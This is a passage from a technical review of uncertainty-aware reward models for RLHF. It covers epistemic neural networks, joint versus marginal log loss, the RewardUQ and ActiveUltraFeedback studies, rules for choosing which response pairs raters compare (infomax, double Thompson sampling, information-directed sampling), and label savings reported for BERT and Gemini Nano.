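Theorem 2 concerns an agent that chooses the best action under its joint prediction. Developers who gather data with an ENN often use Thompson sampling instead, which draws one value of $z$ and takes the action with the highest predicted reward given that value.

*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* explains why joint predictions should matter here too. It extends the earlier choice between a fair coin and an all-or-nothing coin to 1,000 actions, of which 999 are fair coins and one is all-or-nothing. An agent that relies on marginal predictions takes 1,000 steps on average to try the all-or-nothing coin. With correct joint predictions, half the particles rank that coin first, so Thompson sampling tries it after two steps on average.

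The researchers then tested this with neural networks. They generated 1,000 actions, each a list of 100 random numbers. A random network with two hidden layers of 50 units determined each action's probability of yielding a reward of 1 instead of 0. An agent chose among these actions 50,000 times, updating its own network after each choice, and the researchers averaged the results over 30 random seeds. They compared six ways of building the agent's network, including a single ordinary network, ensembles with and without prior functions, dropout and an epinet. They measured performance by regret, the expected reward that an agent lost by not always taking the best action.

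They also scored the same six methods on the Neural Testbed, first on one label at a time and then on batches of ten, and compared these scores with each method's performance on the decision problem.

| Prediction quality on the Testbed | Correlation with decision performance | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One label at a time | −0.01 | −0.23 to 0.21 |
| Ten labels jointly | 0.73 | 0.65 to 0.81 |

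The epinet had the lowest regret throughout the 50,000 steps.

The correlation of 0.73 is good evidence that joint loss measures something useful. The near-zero correlation for marginal loss shows that it can't be used to choose between well-tuned methods, but not that accurate marginal predictions are unimportant. After tuning, most of the methods were statistically indistinguishable in their marginal predictions, and when methods score about the same, the score can't explain differences in their performance.

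These correlations also come from only six methods. Each method ran with several seeds, so the plots contain many points, but those points aren't independent evidence about how a seventh method would behave. The decision problem came from the same kind of random network as the Testbed problems, which favours a strong correlation.

The paper partly addresses this last concern with bsuite, a collection of small, hand-designed reinforcement-learning tasks. Methods that made better joint predictions on the Testbed again performed better, while the quality of their marginal predictions was not strongly related to performance. The methods differed most on tasks that require efficient exploration, and only the epinet and the ensemble with prior functions consistently solved the large versions. An ordinary ensemble did about as well as a single network, even though its members started from different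 random weights.

None of these tasks involves text or human preferences. The closest evidence for reward models comes from the 2024 study, where the learning rate with the best joint loss also worked best when the reward model was used to choose comparisons. The researchers tried only three learning rates, so the agreement isn't strong evidence.

### Limits of the joint log loss

Better marginal predictions lower the joint loss even if a model represents no epistemic uncertainty, because the product of more accurate probabilities is also more accurate. For example, Osband and colleagues found that a network with several inputs and outputs predicted single ImageNet labels better than an ordinary ResNet but was no better at modelling how labels vary together.

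A developer can separate the two effects by scoring the same ENN twice, first using one $z$ for all ten labels in a product, as usual, and then drawing a new $z$ for each label. The marginal predictions are identical in both, so any difference in score comes from the correlations between labels. If sharing $z$ doesn't lower the score, the particles' disagreement isn't improving the joint predictions.

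The size of the network's outputs also affects the score. Osband and colleagues found that making predictions more extreme after training greatly improved the epinet's joint loss and improved the other measures less. This may be partly because the ImageNet test repeats one label for each image, which favours particles that are each nearly certain. Doing the same to a reward model's predictions could make it overconfident about matters of taste.

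Dyadic sampling also barely tests how uncertainty is shared between different pairs. Two random anchors are usually almost unrelated, so most of the correlation in a batch comes from repeated labels on the same pair. An ENN with the right spread but a separate random number for each pair could therefore score almost perfectly, despite the weakness described earlier. Rewording the responses would reveal whether the ENN relies on exact input matches, but testing whether uncertainty generalises to related questions requires different but related anchors, such as two questions about gifts.

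The joint loss also assumes a particular way of learning from labels. By the chain rule of probability,

$$-\ln \hat P(c_1,\dots,c_\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} -\ln \hat P(c_t \mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1}).$$

Each term is the loss on the next choice after the model has taken the earlier choices into account. An ENN does this by giving more weight to the particles that predicted those choices well, as Bayes' rule did with Model B's two hypotheses.

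The reward models in RLHF experiments instead weight the particles equally and adjust the networks by gradient descent. A low joint loss shows that some particles fit the labels well, but a few gradient steps may not move the whole ensemble towards those particles' predictions.

Kirsch, Kossen and Gal study this connection in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning* (2022). They agree that joint predictions matter for choosing data, and note that a model's joint predictions are consistent with the chain rule only if the model updates by Bayes' rule. They examine models that update this way as labels arrive, without retraining. They also propose new experimental settings that they consider realistic and challenging. Their results are preliminary and use dropout on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

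A harder test for a reward model would apply the same idea to the normal training procedure. The developer would reveal some labels, update the model on them, and score its predictions on related comparisons. This takes more computation than dyadic sampling, but it tests how the developer will actually update the model.

### Comparing methods on preference data

*RewardUQ*, which the ETH Zurich researchers released in February 2026, compares four kinds of reward model on human-preference benchmarks. It measures uncertainty through confidence bounds instead of joint predictions.

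| Method | Source of disagreement | Largest backbone |
|---|---|---|
| MLP heads | 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units | 32 billion parameters |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 sets of rank-16 corrections, each with a linear head | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 masks before the last layer of a trained policy | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | A normal distribution over the head's weights | 32 billion |

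The dropout method uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO trains the language model itself on comparisons and infers a response's reward from how much training raised its log probability. The Bayesian linear head uses a Laplace approximation, but the researchers leave the weights $p_i(1-p_i)$ out of the curvature formula so that updating the matrix takes less computation. Since those weights never exceed 0.25, omitting them counts every comparison as at least four times as informative as it should be.

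The backbones came from two families. Qwen3 models are general-purpose language models, and those used here have 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen3 models trained further on about 26 million preference pairs, and have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers chose settings using UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 62,000 training comparisons. They also trained each method on Skywork's 77,000 comparisons and on 273,000 comparisons from the Tulu 3 project. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

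Each method outputs a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$ for every response, which give the bounds $r \pm \beta u$. To get the upper bound on the probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$, *RewardUQ* combines the highest plausible reward for $y$ with the lowest for $y'$:

$$\overline p = \sigma\big(r(x,y) + \beta u(x,y) - r(x,y') + \beta u(x,y')\big).$$

The lower bound reverses the signs on both uncertainty terms. The multiplier $\beta$ was 2 for the MLP heads and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian linear head.

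This construction doesn't account for the way uncertainty shared by the two responses cancels when their rewards are subtracted. In the earlier epinet example, each necklace answer had a reward with a standard deviation of about 3, but the standard deviation of their difference was only 0.5. If the average rewards are equal and $\beta=2$, bounds based on the difference run from 0.27 to 0.73, while the *RewardUQ* bounds run from almost 0 to almost 1. The penalty that keeps rewards centred near zero reduces this problem by shrinking shared offsets, but the bounds still don't measure uncertainty about the difference.

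To test the bounds, the researchers grouped comparisons with similar lower bounds into bins. In each bin, they checked whether raters chose the first response less often than the average lower bound. If the average lower bound is 0.70 and raters chose the first response 64% of the time, the error is 0.06. A rate above 70% counts as no error. Including every comparison in both orders makes the errors of the upper and lower bounds equal.

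A bin average can hide errors on individual pairs. Suppose the lower bound is 0.70 for every pair in a bin, and the true choice probability is 0.90 for half the pairs and 0.55 for the rest. The average is 0.725, which is above the bound, so the bin shows no error even though the bound is too high for half the pairs. Bounds of 0 and 1 would also always pass, so the test needs a second measure that scores narrower bounds higher.

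That measure is the ranking score. A prediction counts as confident if the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. If $T$ and $F$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and $CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of confident ones among them, the score is

$$\frac{CT}{T+\alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F+\alpha T}, \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

The researchers choose $\alpha=0.2$ as a compromise between two problems they describe. At $\alpha=0$, the score depends only on what share of correct predictions and what share of incorrect predictions are confident, so a more accurate model may not score higher. At $\alpha=1$, the score doesn't depend on whether unconfident predictions are right.

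The compromise can still favour a model with no uncertainty estimates. Suppose a model predicts 80 of 100 comparisons correctly, and is confident on 40 of the correct predictions and 4 of the incorrect ones. Its score is $40/84 - 4/36 = 0.37$. If its intervals shrank to zero width, every prediction would count as confident and the score would rise to $80/84 - 20/36 = 0.40$. The researchers rejected settings with poor calibration before ranking the rest, but an ordinary model with well-calibrated choice probabilities could pass that check.

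The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the MLP heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting backbone had the largest effects. Starting from a Skywork model helped most with the MLP heads and the Bayesian linear head, the two methods that keep the backbone fixed. With a general Qwen3 model as the starting point, these two did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which adapt the backbone to preferences. This fits the limitation of shared embeddings described earlier.

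The benefit of a Skywork backbone may be hard to obtain in practice. A developer who wants to collect less human feedback probably doesn't have 26 million preference pairs, so the benefit depends on whether someone else's pairs reflect preferences similar to the ones the developer wants to model.

Larger backbones brought diminishing improvements in the ranking score, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration differed less between methods. The usual calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and observed choice rates, was typically below 0.10. The error of the bounds was typically below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of MLP heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

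For two of the ten backbones, the search selected an MLP ensemble with no regularisation towards its starting weights, and for three it selected one with no penalty to centre the rewards. Either these terms matter less than their purpose suggests, or the selection procedure doesn't reliably detect their benefits.

*RewardUQ* doesn't test an epinet or an ensemble with fixed prior networks, so it can't show which of the designs in the DeepMind work is better. The researchers also deliberately avoided using the uncertainty estimates to gather new comparisons, so that they could separate the quality of the estimates from the effects of policy training. But a method that ranks well on a fixed benchmark could still choose uninformative comparisons.

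### A checklist for developers

No single score covers everything that a developer needs from the uncertainty estimates. These tests run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Test | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|
| Score held-out choices one at a time and compare with an ordinary reward model | The ENN's marginal loss is clearly higher, so disagreement between particles is harming its predictions |
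| Compare the confidence bounds with observed choice rates | Choice rates fall outside the bounds, or the bounds are so wide that this can't happen |
| Score ten independent labels on two pairs, then repeat with a new $z$ for each label | Sharing one $z$ gives no lower loss |
| Repeat the joint test with reworded responses and related questions | The advantage disappears when the inputs aren't exact copies |
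| Add many comparisons on one topic and measure the disagreement again | Disagreement stays the same on that topic, or falls just as much on unrelated topics |
| Reveal some labels, update the model as usual, and score related comparisons | Predictions with high uncertainty change no more than the others, or change without improving |
| Gather comparisons using the uncertainty estimates and compare with random selection | Both need about the same number of comparisons to reach the same accuracy |

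## Choosing which responses to show a rater

A language model can produce many responses to a prompt, but a rater compares only two of them. Dwaracherla and colleagues sampled 100 candidates per prompt, which makes 4,950 possible pairs, and Asghari and colleagues sampled 16, which makes 120. A selection rule determines which pair the rater sees. Some rules use one score for each response, while others use its scores under many particles.

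### Rules without uncertainty estimates

Passive exploration, the standard practice described earlier, shows the rater two distinct samples from the language model without using the reward model.

Boltzmann exploration uses an ordinary reward model with one score $r_n$ per response:

1. Sample $N$ responses from the language model.
2. Give response $n$ the probability $q_n = e^{r_n/\tau} / \sum_m e^{r_m/\tau}$.
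3. Draw two different responses with these probabilities.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the rule favours high scores. The rule picks nearly random pairs when $\tau$ is very high, and nearly always picks the two highest-scoring responses when $\tau$ is very low. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that low temperatures worked best, and that separate temperatures for the two responses didn't help.

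This rule doesn't distinguish a response that raters have repeatedly rejected from one whose reward is still very uncertain. Suppose many comparisons support scores of 2 and 1.9 for two responses. A third has a score of 0 because half the particles give it 4 and the other half give it −4. At a temperature of 0.1, the third response is about 500 million times less likely to be drawn first than the best-scoring one. The rater will almost never see it, even though it has an even chance of being the best.

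A developer with an ordinary reward model could instead pick the pair whose predicted choice probability is closest to 0.5, but that would use many labels on questions of taste. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes the same fault in maximum entropy sampling, an older method that can repeatedly query the points with the noisiest labels.

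### Infomax

Infomax looks for pairs on which the particles disagree:

1. Sample $N$ responses.
2. Draw $M$ values of the epistemic index, $z_1,\dots,z_M$, and compute every response's reward under each.
3. For every pair and every index, compute the choice probability $p_m = \sigma\big(r(x,y \mid z_m) - r(x,y' \mid z_m)\big)$.
4. Show the rater the pair for which $p_1,\dots,p_M$ have the largest sample variance.

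For step 3, Dwaracherla and colleagues print the formula $R/(R+R')$, where $R$ and $R'$ are the two rewards. This must be a misprint for $e^R/(e^R+e^{R'})$, which equals the logistic formula above. Their training loss includes the exponentials, and with rewards of 1 and −3 the printed version gives −0.5, which isn't a probability.

The following example has four responses and four equally likely particles.

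| Particle | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −3 |

Every particle ranks A and B above C and D. The particles disagree about which of A and B is better, but the two rewards differ by only 1, so the probability of choosing A is either 0.73 or 0.27, and the sample variance is 0.07. The particles also disagree about C and D, whose rewards differ by 4, so the probability of choosing C is either 0.98 or 0.02, and the variance is 0.31. Each of the other four pairs has a variance of 0.016.

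Infomax therefore shows C and D to the rater, although neither is the best response under any particle. Dwaracherla and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can use labels to refine the reward estimate for a response that earlier feedback has shown to be poor.

### Double Thompson sampling

Double Thompson sampling looks for responses that might be the best. Huasen Wu and Xin Liu proposed it in 2016 for dueling bandits, which are decision problems where the only feedback is which of two options won. Dwaracherla and colleagues apply it as follows:

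1. Sample $N$ responses.
2. Draw an index $z$ and take the response with the highest reward under $z$.
3. Draw another index $z'$ and take the response with the highest reward under $z'$. If it is the same response, draw again, up to $K$ times.
4. If no draw gives a different response, pick the second one at random.

In the example, particles 1 and 3 rank A first, while particles 2 and 4 rank B first, so the rule compares A and B. With $K=30$, the value in the 2024 experiments, the chance of reaching the random fallback is about one in a billion.

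Double Thompson sampling depends on which response each particle ranks first, not by how much. If half the particles score A above B by 0.02 and the other half score B above A by the same margin, the rule still compares them. The predicted probability that the rater chooses A varies only between 0.495 and 0.505 across particles, so a label provides almost no information, and choosing the wrong response would lower the reward by only 0.02.

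The rule also gets little information from the particles once they agree on the winner. If all ten heads in the 2024 reward model rank A first, the rule always picks the second response at random, even if the heads disagree strongly about the other candidates. If nine heads rank A first and one ranks B first, thirty draws miss that one head about 4% of the time.

### Disagreement about rewards and disagreement about choices

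Infomax measures the variance of the choice probability rather than the variance of each reward. Suppose one particle gives two responses rewards of 5 and 4, and another gives them −5 and −6. The particles disagree by 10 about each reward, but both predict that raters choose the first response with probability 0.73, so a label on this pair gives no information about which particle is right.

Houlsby and colleagues give the general relation for a model that predicts preferences from the difference between two values. The variance of the difference is

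$$\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(r') - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,r').$$

Here the variance of the difference between the two rewards is $25 + 25 - 2\times25 = 0$. A method that stores only a mean and a standard deviation for each response can't calculate this because it doesn't keep the covariance.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses such a method to build preference datasets. Thirty open-weight language models each answer every prompt, an ensemble of MLP heads on a frozen backbone scores the answers, and a selection rule picks two for comparison. A large language model, rather than a human, judges the pair. The paper calculates bounds on rewards and choice probabilities as *RewardUQ* does, using the standard deviation across heads as the uncertainty.

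For the pair above, the mean rewards are 0 and −1, and both standard deviations are 5. With $\beta=1$, the reward intervals run from −5 to 5 and from −6 to 4, which bound the choice probability between 0.0001 and 0.99998. The pair looks almost completely uncertain, although the particles agree exactly on the choice. Melikidze and colleagues reduce the problem with the same centring penalty as *RewardUQ*, but the penalty applies only to training pairs, so the heads can still differ by a shared offset on a new prompt.

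They compare five rules that use these bounds. In the four-particle example with $\beta=1$, the intervals run from 2 to 3 for A and B, and from −3 to 1 for C and D.

| Rule | How it picks a pair | Pair in the example |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | Widest interval for the choice probability | C and D |
| Double Thompson sampling | Draws every reward at random between its bounds and takes the highest, then repeats until a different response comes first | A and B |
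| MaxMinLCB | Takes the response with the best worst-case chance against any rival, then the rival that gives this worst case | A and B |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | Takes the highest response in one random draw and the lowest in another | A or B with C or D |
| DeltaUCB | Highest upper bound on the probability that one response beats the other | A or B with C or D |

Unlike the 2024 version, their double Thompson sampling draws each response's reward separately. When one particle gives two responses rewards of 5 and 4 and the other gives them −5 and −6, separate draws rank the second response higher about 40% of the time, even though both particles rank the first higher. Drawing one particle for all responses avoids this mistake and requires no extra computation when the heads' individual scores are available.

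DRTS and DeltaUCB are new rules with a different purpose from the others. They follow the "delta learning hypothesis" of Geng and colleagues, that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for training than how good either one is. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a wide gap gives a clearer training signal than a choice between two strong responses. They use the resulting comparisons to train new models, including by direct preference optimisation, so a pair can be useful even when its label is easy to predict. DRTS and DeltaUCB need annotations for only two of the thirty responses, whereas a judge would have to score all thirty to find the best and worst directly.

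### How variance relates to information

Infomax uses variance as a stand-in for information gain, the amount by which a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about which particle is right. Calculating information gain directly is slow. With 16 candidate responses, a developer would have to update the model 240 times for every prompt, once for each of the two possible labels on each of the 120 pairs.

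Houlsby and colleagues avoid the updates by rewriting the information gain in terms of predictions. For a choice between two responses it is

$$h(\bar p) - \frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average choice probability across particles. The entropy $h(p)$ measures how unpredictable a choice with probability $p$ is. The formula is large when the average prediction is uncertain but each particle is confident. It needs only the choice probabilities that infomax has already computed.

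In Model B, the earlier example with hypotheses of 0.9 and 0.1, the average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Each hypothesis alone has an entropy of 0.33 nats, so the gain is 0.37 nats, compared with 0.32 for twice Model B's variance of 0.16.

Twice the variance never exceeds the exact gain, by a result called Pinsker's inequality. The two are close when all the probabilities are near 0.5, but near 0 or 1 the variance can be much too low. It can even reverse the order of two pairs, as here:

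| Probabilities under the two hypotheses | Variance | Exact gain in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.99 and 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.039 |

Infomax would pick the pair with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the exact formula would pick the pair with 0.99 and 0.85. The variance may be the better guide for a developer who wants to rank responses, because both hypotheses agree on the winner in the second pair and the extra information is only about the size of its lead.

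Choosing pairs one prompt at a time can also waste labels within a batch. Suppose two prompts in the same batch of 64 both depend on the same two equally likely hypotheses, one giving the first response a 0.9 chance of being preferred and the other a 0.1 chance. Each label alone provides 0.37 nats of information, but together they provide 0.51 rather than 0.74, because the second label partly repeats the first. The rule of Asghari and colleagues doesn't account for this overlap because it scores pairs for each prompt separately. A joint prediction for several pairs would reveal the overlap.

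### Information about the best response

A label on C and D gives 0.60 nats of information in the four-particle example, more than five times as much as a label on A and B. But none of it helps identify the best response. If the rater chooses C, particles 1 and 4 become more likely. Particle 1 ranks A first and particle 4 ranks B first, so A and B remain equally likely to be the best.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed a rule that counts only information about the best action. It also takes into account the reward lost by acting in order to learn. If $\nu$ is a probability distribution over the available actions, information-directed sampling chooses the $\nu$ that minimises

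$$\frac{\Delta(\nu)^2}{g(\nu)},$$

where $\Delta(\nu)$ is the expected loss compared with the best action, and $g(\nu)$ is the expected information gain about which action is best.

To apply this to comparisons, define the loss as the best response's reward minus the average reward of the two responses shown.

| Pair | Expected loss | Information about the particles | Information about the best response | Squared loss divided by information about the best |
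|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 2.3 |
| C and D | 4 | 0.603 | 0 | infinite |
| One of A and B with one of C and D | 2.25 | 0.072 | 0.008 | about 600 |

Information-directed sampling compares A and B, as double Thompson sampling does. Russo and Van Roy would call the information from C and D irrelevant.

The same pair can become useful when the uncertainty is structured differently. If particles 3 and 4 are removed from the example, A and C win under one remaining particle, and B and D win under the other. A choice of C over D then multiplies the odds for A by 55. A choice of A over B multiplies them by only 2.7, so one label on C and D is worth four matching labels on A and B. Russo and Van Roy call this indirect information, since the rater judges one pair and the developer learns about another. Double Thompson sampling would not show the rater this pair, because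 neither C nor D is ever ranked first.

Even in this case, information-directed sampling compares A and B, because the squared loss divided by information is 2.3 for that pair and 27 for C and D. This choice makes sense if the rater is a user who needs a good answer. A paid rater loses nothing by reading two poor responses, so a developer who pays raters could ignore the loss and show C and D to maximise information about the best response.

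*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) adapts the idea to RLHF in a theoretical analysis. Its algorithms maximise the expected reward plus a term for the information that feedback provides about the unknown environment, rather than minimising a ratio. The paper proves that the total expected loss grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, so the bound on the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

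Asghari and colleagues call their 2026 method "information-directed exploration", but it is infomax, not information-directed sampling in Russo and Van Roy's sense. The rule uses only the variance of the choice probability, so it leaves out expected loss and doesn't distinguish information about the best response from other information.

In one example from Asghari and colleagues, the prompt asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The highest-variance pair of responses is "positive" and "Neutral.", while the lowest-variance pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." In another example, a reading-comprehension question, the highest-variance responses give the same answer but support it in different ways, so a rater's choice would mostly show which explanation the rater prefers. Asghari and colleagues made these selections before training the reward model on any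 comparisons. The variance therefore came from the random heads and the backbone's embeddings, and it mainly shows that the embeddings separate responses that differ in meaning or form.

### Ordering every pair

Besides finding the best response, another reasonable goal is to train a reward model that predicts the preferred response in every pair. Zhao and Jun (2026) pursue this goal in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They point out that a model can identify the best of three responses and still put the other two in the wrong order.

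The setting is a fixed pool of prompts, each with two responses, so the developer chooses which pairs to label rather than which responses to pair up. The reward is linear in fixed embeddings, so if $\delta$ is the difference between a pair's embeddings, the reward difference is $\delta^\top w^*$ for some unknown weights $w^*$. The pool must contain no exact ties.

Let $\lambda_\delta$ be the share of labels that go to a pair, and $p_\delta$ the true probability of choosing its first response. For a logistic choice model, the best allocation solves

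$$\min_\lambda\ \max_\delta\ \frac{\sqrt{\delta^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}\delta}}{|\delta^\top w^*|}, \qquad H(\lambda) = \sum_\delta \lambda_\delta\, p_\delta(1-p_\delta)\,\delta\delta^\top.$$

$H(\lambda)$ is the curvature matrix from the Laplace approximation, averaged over labels and without the penalty term. The numerator is proportional to the standard error of the estimated reward difference, and the denominator is the size of the true difference. The objective therefore gives more labels to pairs close to a tie, where a small error could reverse the order.

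Older design criteria use only the numerator or something similar. G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance over all pairs, and D-optimal design minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. XY-optimal design does divide by a true difference, but it compares pairs of options to find a single winner.

For example, suppose the pool has two pairs whose embeddings differ in separate coordinates, with true reward differences of 1 and 0.25. G-optimal design gives each pair half the labels, while Zhao and Jun's objective gives 93% of them to the pair with the smaller difference. The even split needs 1.9 times as many labels to reach the same worst-case ratio of error to difference.

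The developer doesn't know $w^*$, so the full algorithm works in rounds. After a warm-up, it estimates the weights, computes an allocation for the pairs it hasn't yet settled, collects labels and refits the model. It then removes every pair whose estimated difference exceeds a threshold, halves the threshold and repeats. At the end, it collects fresh labels for all the pairs it queried and fits the final model to only these labels. The fresh labels are necessary because the confidence bound in the proof requires that the choice of pairs not depend on the labels used for the final fit.

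Zhao and Jun prove that, with any probability below 1 that the developer sets, the algorithm orders every pair correctly after a limited number of labels. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the main term in that limit is the square of the minimised ratio above. They call the guarantee "instance-dependent" because the limit is smaller when few pairs are close to a tie. They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels needed by any method that works on all logistic problems. The main term is within a constant factor of this bound, which is about 7 if no reward difference exceeds 4 and about 51 if none exceeds 6.

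The other terms make the full algorithm impractical for a language model. The number of labels in the warm-up grows with at least the square of the embedding's length. For an embedding of 3,584 numbers, the formula requires more than 17 billion labels before the first round begins.

A simpler greedy version has no warm-up. At each step it labels the pair with the largest value of

$$D(\delta) - |\delta^\top \hat w|,$$

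where $\hat w$ is the current estimate of the weights and $D(\delta)$ is half the width of the confidence interval for the reward difference. This is how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. A pair with an estimated difference of 2 and a half-width of 1.5 scores −0.5, because its order is already clear. A pair with an estimate of 0.2 and a half-width of 0.6 scores 0.4, so the rule labels it first, although its interval is narrower.

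Zhao and Jun compare this greedy rule with one that always labels the pair with the widest interval. In their example, one of $d$ unrelated pairs has a reward difference of $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a difference of 1. The number of labels grows as $d/\varepsilon^2$ for the widest-interval rule and as $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$ for the greedy rule, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these expressions are 10,000 and 200.

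A developer could use the greedy rule with an ENN by setting $D(\delta)$ to a multiple of the standard deviation of the reward difference across particles, though Zhao and Jun's theory doesn't cover this. In the four-particle example, the rule would pick C and D, which makes sense if the developer wants to order every pair.

The goal itself can require many labels when raters are divided. A reward difference of 0.01 means that 50.25% of raters prefer the first response. Determining whether that share is above or below one half takes on the order of 40,000 labels, and few developers would care about the answer.

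### Matching the rule to the aim

In the 2024 experiments, the finished system samples 100 responses from an unchanged language model and returns the one with the highest reward. Ranking poor responses in the wrong order has no effect as long as they stay below the best ones. Double Thompson sampling suits this system because it collects labels on responses that could be the best. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this is why infomax did well early in their experiments but later fell behind.

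Infomax suits a developer who wants the reward model to be accurate across the full range of candidates, perhaps because later systems will reuse it. It also suits the 2026 training loop better than the 2024 one. Asghari and colleagues update the policy partly with the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, so the reward model has to score both good and bad responses accurately. The candidates also come from the current policy, which should produce fewer responses like C and D as it improves. But the paper reports no comparison with double Thompson sampling, so this is only a plausible explanation for using infomax there.

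A developer could combine the two approaches by keeping only the responses that at least one particle ranks first, then showing the rater the pair among them with the highest variance. In the four-particle example, this rule compares A and B. With more candidates, it would favour pairs on which a label is informative over pairs that are nearly tied under every particle. It would still miss indirect information, because it excludes every response that no particle ranks first.

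## How much human feedback the method has saved in experiments

To measure how much feedback a method saves, researchers pick a performance level and count the labels each method needs to reach it. A method that needs 3,000 labels where another needs 30,000 is ten times as data-efficient at that level. For language models, the usual measure of performance is the win rate, the average probability that a rater prefers the system's response to a baseline's.

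This ratio can be large even when two methods are close in quality. Suppose passive exploration reaches a win rate of 0.70 after 3,000 labels and 0.72 after 30,000, while a better selection rule reaches 0.72 after 3,000. The better rule reaches 0.72 with a tenth as many labels, but a developer who could collect only 3,000 labels would gain just two percentage points by switching to it.

### Half the labels for BERT

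An early test used classification labels instead of preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2022) attached an epinet to BERT, a Google language model with just over 100 million parameters. They trained it on eight classification tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In one of these tasks, MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

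All the labels start out hidden. At each step, the program draws 40 examples at random, computes how much the predicted class probabilities vary with the epistemic index, and trains on the four with the highest variance. Each label counts towards the total only once, when the program first reveals it. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary BERT on random subsets of the data and chose the best settings and stopping point for each subset afterwards.

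On average across the tasks, the epinet matched the ordinary model's full-data performance with half the labels. The extra network alone doesn't explain this, because the same epinet did much worse when the researchers trained it on randomly selected examples, and on many tasks it never matched the ordinary model.

Osband and colleagues also tried selecting examples with uncertain predictions, measured by the entropy of the average prediction or by the gap in probability between the two most likely classes. Neither rule distinguishes ambiguous examples from unfamiliar ones. Learning levelled off early under both, and on MNLI neither matched the ordinary model trained on all the data. Of the experiments with language models, this one gives the most direct evidence that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty saves labels, because it includes rules that use uncertainty without making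 that distinction.

Selecting by information gain instead of variance made almost no difference. Ensembles and dropout also saved labels, but they needed more computation than the epinet. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had earlier found ensembles ineffective for estimating uncertainty in language models. The BERT study, which Irving co-authored, found the opposite.

### A tenth of the comparisons for Gemini Nano

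In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues tested rules for selecting which two responses a rater compares. They used prompts from Anthropic's public dataset of requests for help. In each round, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses to each of 32 prompts, a rule picked two responses per prompt, and a simulated rater chose between them. The researchers then updated the reward model but left Gemini Nano unchanged.

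The win rate was measured on 2,048 prompts from a separate evaluation set. For each prompt, the system sampled 100 responses and returned the one with the highest reward. The simulator then gave the probability of preferring that response to a single response from Gemini Nano. This best-of-100 procedure stands in for training the policy. Sampling fewer responses keeps the output closer to what Gemini Nano would normally write, much as the penalty for moving away from the reference model does in training.

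The simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini Pro, a much larger model than Gemini Nano, and trained on human comparisons from Anthropic. It predicted 75.5% of held-out human choices about helpfulness. Its choices are typically about as noisy as a 75–25 split, so it should predict roughly three quarters of human choices if its probabilities were right. Its average noise therefore looks realistic, although this doesn't show that it makes the same distinctions as people.

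Averaged over five random seeds, double Thompson sampling had the highest win rates. With about 3,000 comparisons, it matched the performance that passive exploration reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well in the early rounds but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling.

Of the rules that did not use uncertainty estimates, Boltzmann exploration performed best. By varying its temperatures, the researchers in effect tested several simple rules, including showing the two highest-scoring responses and pairing the highest-scoring one with a random alternative. None did as well as double Thompson sampling. The ENN and the ordinary reward model had similar marginal losses after 40,000 comparisons, so the advantage probably comes from the comparisons the ENN selected rather than from better predictions on any given set of comparisons.

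Larger ensembles improved double Thompson sampling up to about ten particles, with only marginal gains beyond that. The researchers also suggest, based on the shape of their curves, that the percentage saving grows with the amount of feedback, but they admit this evidence isn't conclusive.

Double Thompson sampling saves labels but requires more generated text. With 100 candidates per prompt, 3,000 comparisons take 300,000 responses, while 30,000 passive comparisons take 60,000, at two responses each. This is worthwhile if a human judgement costs much more than generating a hundred responses.

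The label counts also leave out labels used for tuning. A full grid of the ENN settings the researchers tried has 135 combinations, and each would need its own labels because different settings lead the system to select different comparisons. Simulated labels take almost no effort to produce, but a developer with human raters could easily use more labels on tuning than the selection rule saves.

### How one wrong ranking recovered

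Dwaracherla and colleagues also followed the predictions for a single prompt from the evaluation set, comparing the response that double Thompson sampling eventually settled on with the one Boltzmann exploration settled on. The simulator selects the double Thompson sampling response 57.5% of the time.

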